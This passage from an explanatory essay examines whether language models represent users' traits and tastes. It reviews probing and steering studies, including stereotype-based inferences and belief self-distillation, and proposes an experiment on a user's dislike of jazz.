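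Garg calls the score one can get from the wording a floor, and suggests asking how much of the distance from the floor to the best possible score a probe covers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, this is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter. But the floor could lie anywhere from 0.89 to 0.94, so the figure means little. For education, the probe scored slightly below the floor. Some of the clues weren't about the users. When Garg trained the text classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, apparently because the two models wrote such characters differently.

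The probes' accuracy therefore can't show that Llama-2-Chat represents its users. It can't rule this out either, because a model that represented the user's gender very well would get the same score. The rise in accuracy across layers is also inconclusive, because later layers may only make the clues easier to detect with a linear probe.

Other well-known probes do better in this comparison. In one study, researchers trained probes to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested them on statements about translations between Spanish and English words. The probes were right 97% of the time. A text classifier with the same training was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, because clues in the wording of statements about numbers don't help with translations. The probes therefore covered about 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and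 a perfect score.

The model trained on Othello moves gives a more mixed result. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty scored 74%. A classifier given who had placed each disc, but not which discs had since changed colour, did better, classifying 80% of the squares correctly. But a linear probe for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent scored 99%, against a baseline of 81%. The model apparently represented the board from the current player's side. A probe for "dislikes jazz" could similarly fail because the model represents the user's taste differently, for example as a ranking of genres.

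### Guesses from stereotypes

A model may also infer things that the user never said. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, in which a simulated user brought up six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, sometimes after stating an attribute such as being 16 years old. The six items were either neutral, like bread, or fitted a stereotype, like miso soup for Asian people.

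The researchers trained their probes only on the opening messages, with an extra category for "no information". The probes could not have learned from these messages that people who eat miso soup are often Asian, so if they classified such a user as Asian, the association had to come from the language model. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items and 7.4% of neutral ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

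When users asked directly, with questions like "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user with such interests asked for a story about attending a festival of their culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. This is the opposite of the gap between recall and action, because the model's guess affected its writing but not its answer to a direct question.

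When users' interests didn't fit the stereotype for their gender, the probe got their gender wrong in up to 38.6% of Llama's conversations, even though they had stated it. These errors are bad for users, but a representationalist should look for them, since a state that can never be false isn't a belief. If a man says he is a man and then asks about clothing design, the model may represent him as a woman. However, the probe may only have detected that the conversation is about things people associate with women.

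Probes trained on plain statements can also fail on real conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on messages like "I don't have much money" followed by an unrelated request. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations, where guessing would give about 0.34. The correct answer for a real conversation was the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question about the user, which varied somewhat with the question's wording. This variation can't explain most of the failure, because probes trained on real conversations scored at least 0.70 on the same task.

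A probe trained on "I don't like jazz" might therefore miss a user who merely describes leaving concerts early. The result also makes Neplenbroek and colleagues' exact percentages less reliable. Even in their neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". The festival story is better evidence that stereotypes affected the model, because it doesn't depend on a probe.

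### Changing the activations

Researchers can find information in the activations that the model never uses. To test for use, they can change the activations while leaving the text alone, which they call steering:

h′ = h + Nv

The vector v is a direction, often the w of a probe, and N sets how far to push.

For each attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. They steered Llama-2-Chat towards contrasting users, such as a rich one and a poor one, and asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its user. GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time. The directions that steered best came from probes trained at the end of the user's last message, although these probes read the attributes slightly less accurately than the others. In one example, the model first listed direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after being steered towards a poorer user, it replied that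 there were no direct flights.

Garg's reanalysis doesn't undermine this result, because the question was the same each time and only the activations differed. The test shows that the direction can affect replies. But a direction that represented "suggest cheap options", regardless of who was travelling, would also have passed the test.

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, come closest to the jazz case because they looked for tastes. They studied a language model, designed by other researchers, that predicts how many stars someone would give a film or TV programme from a written profile of their tastes. When they edited a profile in steps from romantic comedies to crime thrillers, the model's activations shifted smoothly. They then trained a probe to predict from the activations which genre each of 1,500 real reviewers had mostly reviewed.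 It was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 53.0% for always answering "romance". Profiles with similar activations mostly had vocabulary in common rather than tastes.

The edits didn't lead to suitable recommendations either. The change to crime thrillers raised the predicted ratings for crime, action and romance by about the same amount. The researchers then steered the activations directly from romance towards crime. A probe's probability that the user preferred crime rose from 0.064 to 1.000, but the average predicted rating for crime titles fell slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984 stars. Their average rank among 330 titles moved by at most 0.2 places.

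Mamie and van den Bergh point out that the method partly guarantees a change in the probe's reading. In the two-number example, subtracting twice w from h gives (−1, −2), which lowers the probability of disliking jazz from 0.88 to about 0.05. This drop follows from the arithmetic and would happen even if the model ignored the vector.

They trace the failure to how the model was trained. Its training data included only titles that each person had chosen to review, so it could do well by learning how generous each reviewer was and how good each title was. When it had to pick a title someone had reviewed from among 99 others, it did no better than chance with descriptions of the titles, and barely better without them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about chat assistants, which learn differently. It does show that a model's internal state can change from one taste to another, according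 to a probe, without usefully changing what the model recommends.

### Belief self-distillation

Holmov and colleagues tried to avoid this by training for reading and steering together. Their method has four steps:

1. A model processes a real conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The researchers vary the order of the options and average the probabilities.
2. They take the model's vector for the conversation, h, and compress it into a much shorter one, v = Ah, with 128 entries.
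3. A second copy of the model receives a question about the user but not the conversation. They add the short vector to its activations, so that h′ becomes h + Bv, where h is now the second copy's own vector.
4. They adjust A and B until the second copy's probabilities match those from the first step.

Neither copy's weights change, and the second copy has never processed the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user has to come through the 128 numbers.

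Probes predicted the model's answers about the user almost as well from the short vectors as from the full ones, scoring 0.66 to 0.68 instead of 0.70 to 0.72. Steering worked much better with the short vectors than with the full ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed the model's answers about the user to the intended ones 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the full vectors and 13% for random vectors of the same size. In the other two models, steering with the short vectors succeeded 51% and 44% of the time. The changes weren't very precise, since changing one attribute in Llama also altered answers about the others 37% of the time on average.

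Most of these tests used the same kind of multiple-choice question that the researchers had trained A and B on, so they are weaker evidence than an effect on a new task would be. Holmov and colleagues also give some examples of changed stories and film recommendations. They found that changing the state for the user's intentions affected how often Llama refused harmful requests, while changing the state for gender had no more effect than a random change.

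A "belief" here is whatever the model answers about the user, whether or not it is true. The short vectors were very similar for all users, and their average corresponded to a European man with a middle income. A reading of "male" may therefore be the model's default rather than something it inferred from the conversation. None of the 13 attributes was a taste, such as a dislike of jazz.

### From her remark or from an assumption

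If a model has a state for "dislikes jazz", that state may come from the user's remark or from an assumption about people her age. Brink and colleagues trained probes to tell whether an answer came from the context or the weights, which might help distinguish the two. The probes passed some demanding checks, including one in which the model already knew the answer and received an irrelevant paragraph with the question. The probe still attributed 92% of answers to the weights, so it wasn't just detecting the added paragraph.

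In a harder check, the researchers used paragraphs that contained the words of the correct answer but weren't about the question. A linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more flexible classifier's fell to 0.54, close to chance. The flexible classifier had apparently learned to look for repeated words. In the jazz case, it might attribute a recommendation to the context only because the user had mentioned jazz in an essay question.

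Even a perfect probe of this kind wouldn't fully separate the remark from the assumption. A guess based on the user's age draws on both the context, which contains "I'm 22", and the weights, which contain the stereotype about young people. A more direct test is to vary her age and her remark separately, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did with identities and interests, and see which one changes the model's internal state.

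### Present, about the user, and used

A model's activations can contain information about a dislike of jazz that isn't about this user. Even if the information is about her, it may not affect what the model recommends. Researchers need separate tests for whether the information is present, whether it is about this user, and whether it affects recommendations, but one experiment on jazz could include all three.

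To show that the information is present, researchers need conversations in which the wording doesn't give the preference away. Suppose the assistant mentions two kinds of music in random order, and the user rejects one of them by its position:

| Order in the assistant's message | User's reply | What she dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz, country | "I can't stand the first kind" | Jazz |
| Jazz, country | "I can't stand the second kind" | Country |
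| Country, jazz | "I can't stand the first kind" | Country |
| Country, jazz | "I can't stand the second kind" | Jazz |

Every word appears equally often with each answer, so a classifier that adds up evidence from single words and short phrases can do no better than chance. A more flexible classifier could learn the combinations, so the researchers should also test on phrasings absent from the training data of both the classifier and the probe, such as "anything but the latter". For the intervention, they swap the two kinds of music in the assistant's message and leave the user's reply unchanged. If the probe's reading changes from jazz to country, the model has connected "the first kind" to the music it refers to.

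That reading might still mean only that someone in the conversation dislikes jazz. To check whether the state is about the user, the researchers can have her write "My brother can't stand the first kind". The probe should then give no reading for her own taste. They can also describe both people's tastes and swap the internal labels that bind each taste to a person, as Feng and Steinhardt did with Alice and Bob. If she dislikes jazz and her brother loves it, the swap should add jazz clubs to her itinerary and remove the jazz record from the list of presents for him. If steering towards a dislike of jazz removes both the clubs and the record, the state is about jazz in general rather than about her.

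To test whether the model uses the state, the researchers leave her remark in the context and replace the state with one copied from a conversation in which she loves jazz. Jazz clubs should return to her itinerary, and restaurants with live jazz to her dinner list, while the hotels stay the same. Copying a state that the model itself produced is safer than steering strongly in one direction. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that as they steered more strongly, answers eventually contained only the name of the user's group. The researchers also need to compare the results with those of a random change of the same size, because random vectors alone changed 27% of the answers in one of Holmov and colleagues' models.

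A successful replacement shows that the state can change the recommendations, but the model may not normally rely on it. The researchers should therefore also erase the state while leaving everything else in place. If the model starts recommending jazz clubs again, it was relying on the state. If it still leaves them out, attention may be carrying the information straight from her remark each time the model picks a word, and the researchers would also have to alter the keys and values stored for the remark. They might find that itineraries, restaurants and presents each depend on a different link to the remark. A representationalist would have to decide whether these links amount to one belief about her, or whether the model is more like Assistant B, with its separate rule for every kind of request.
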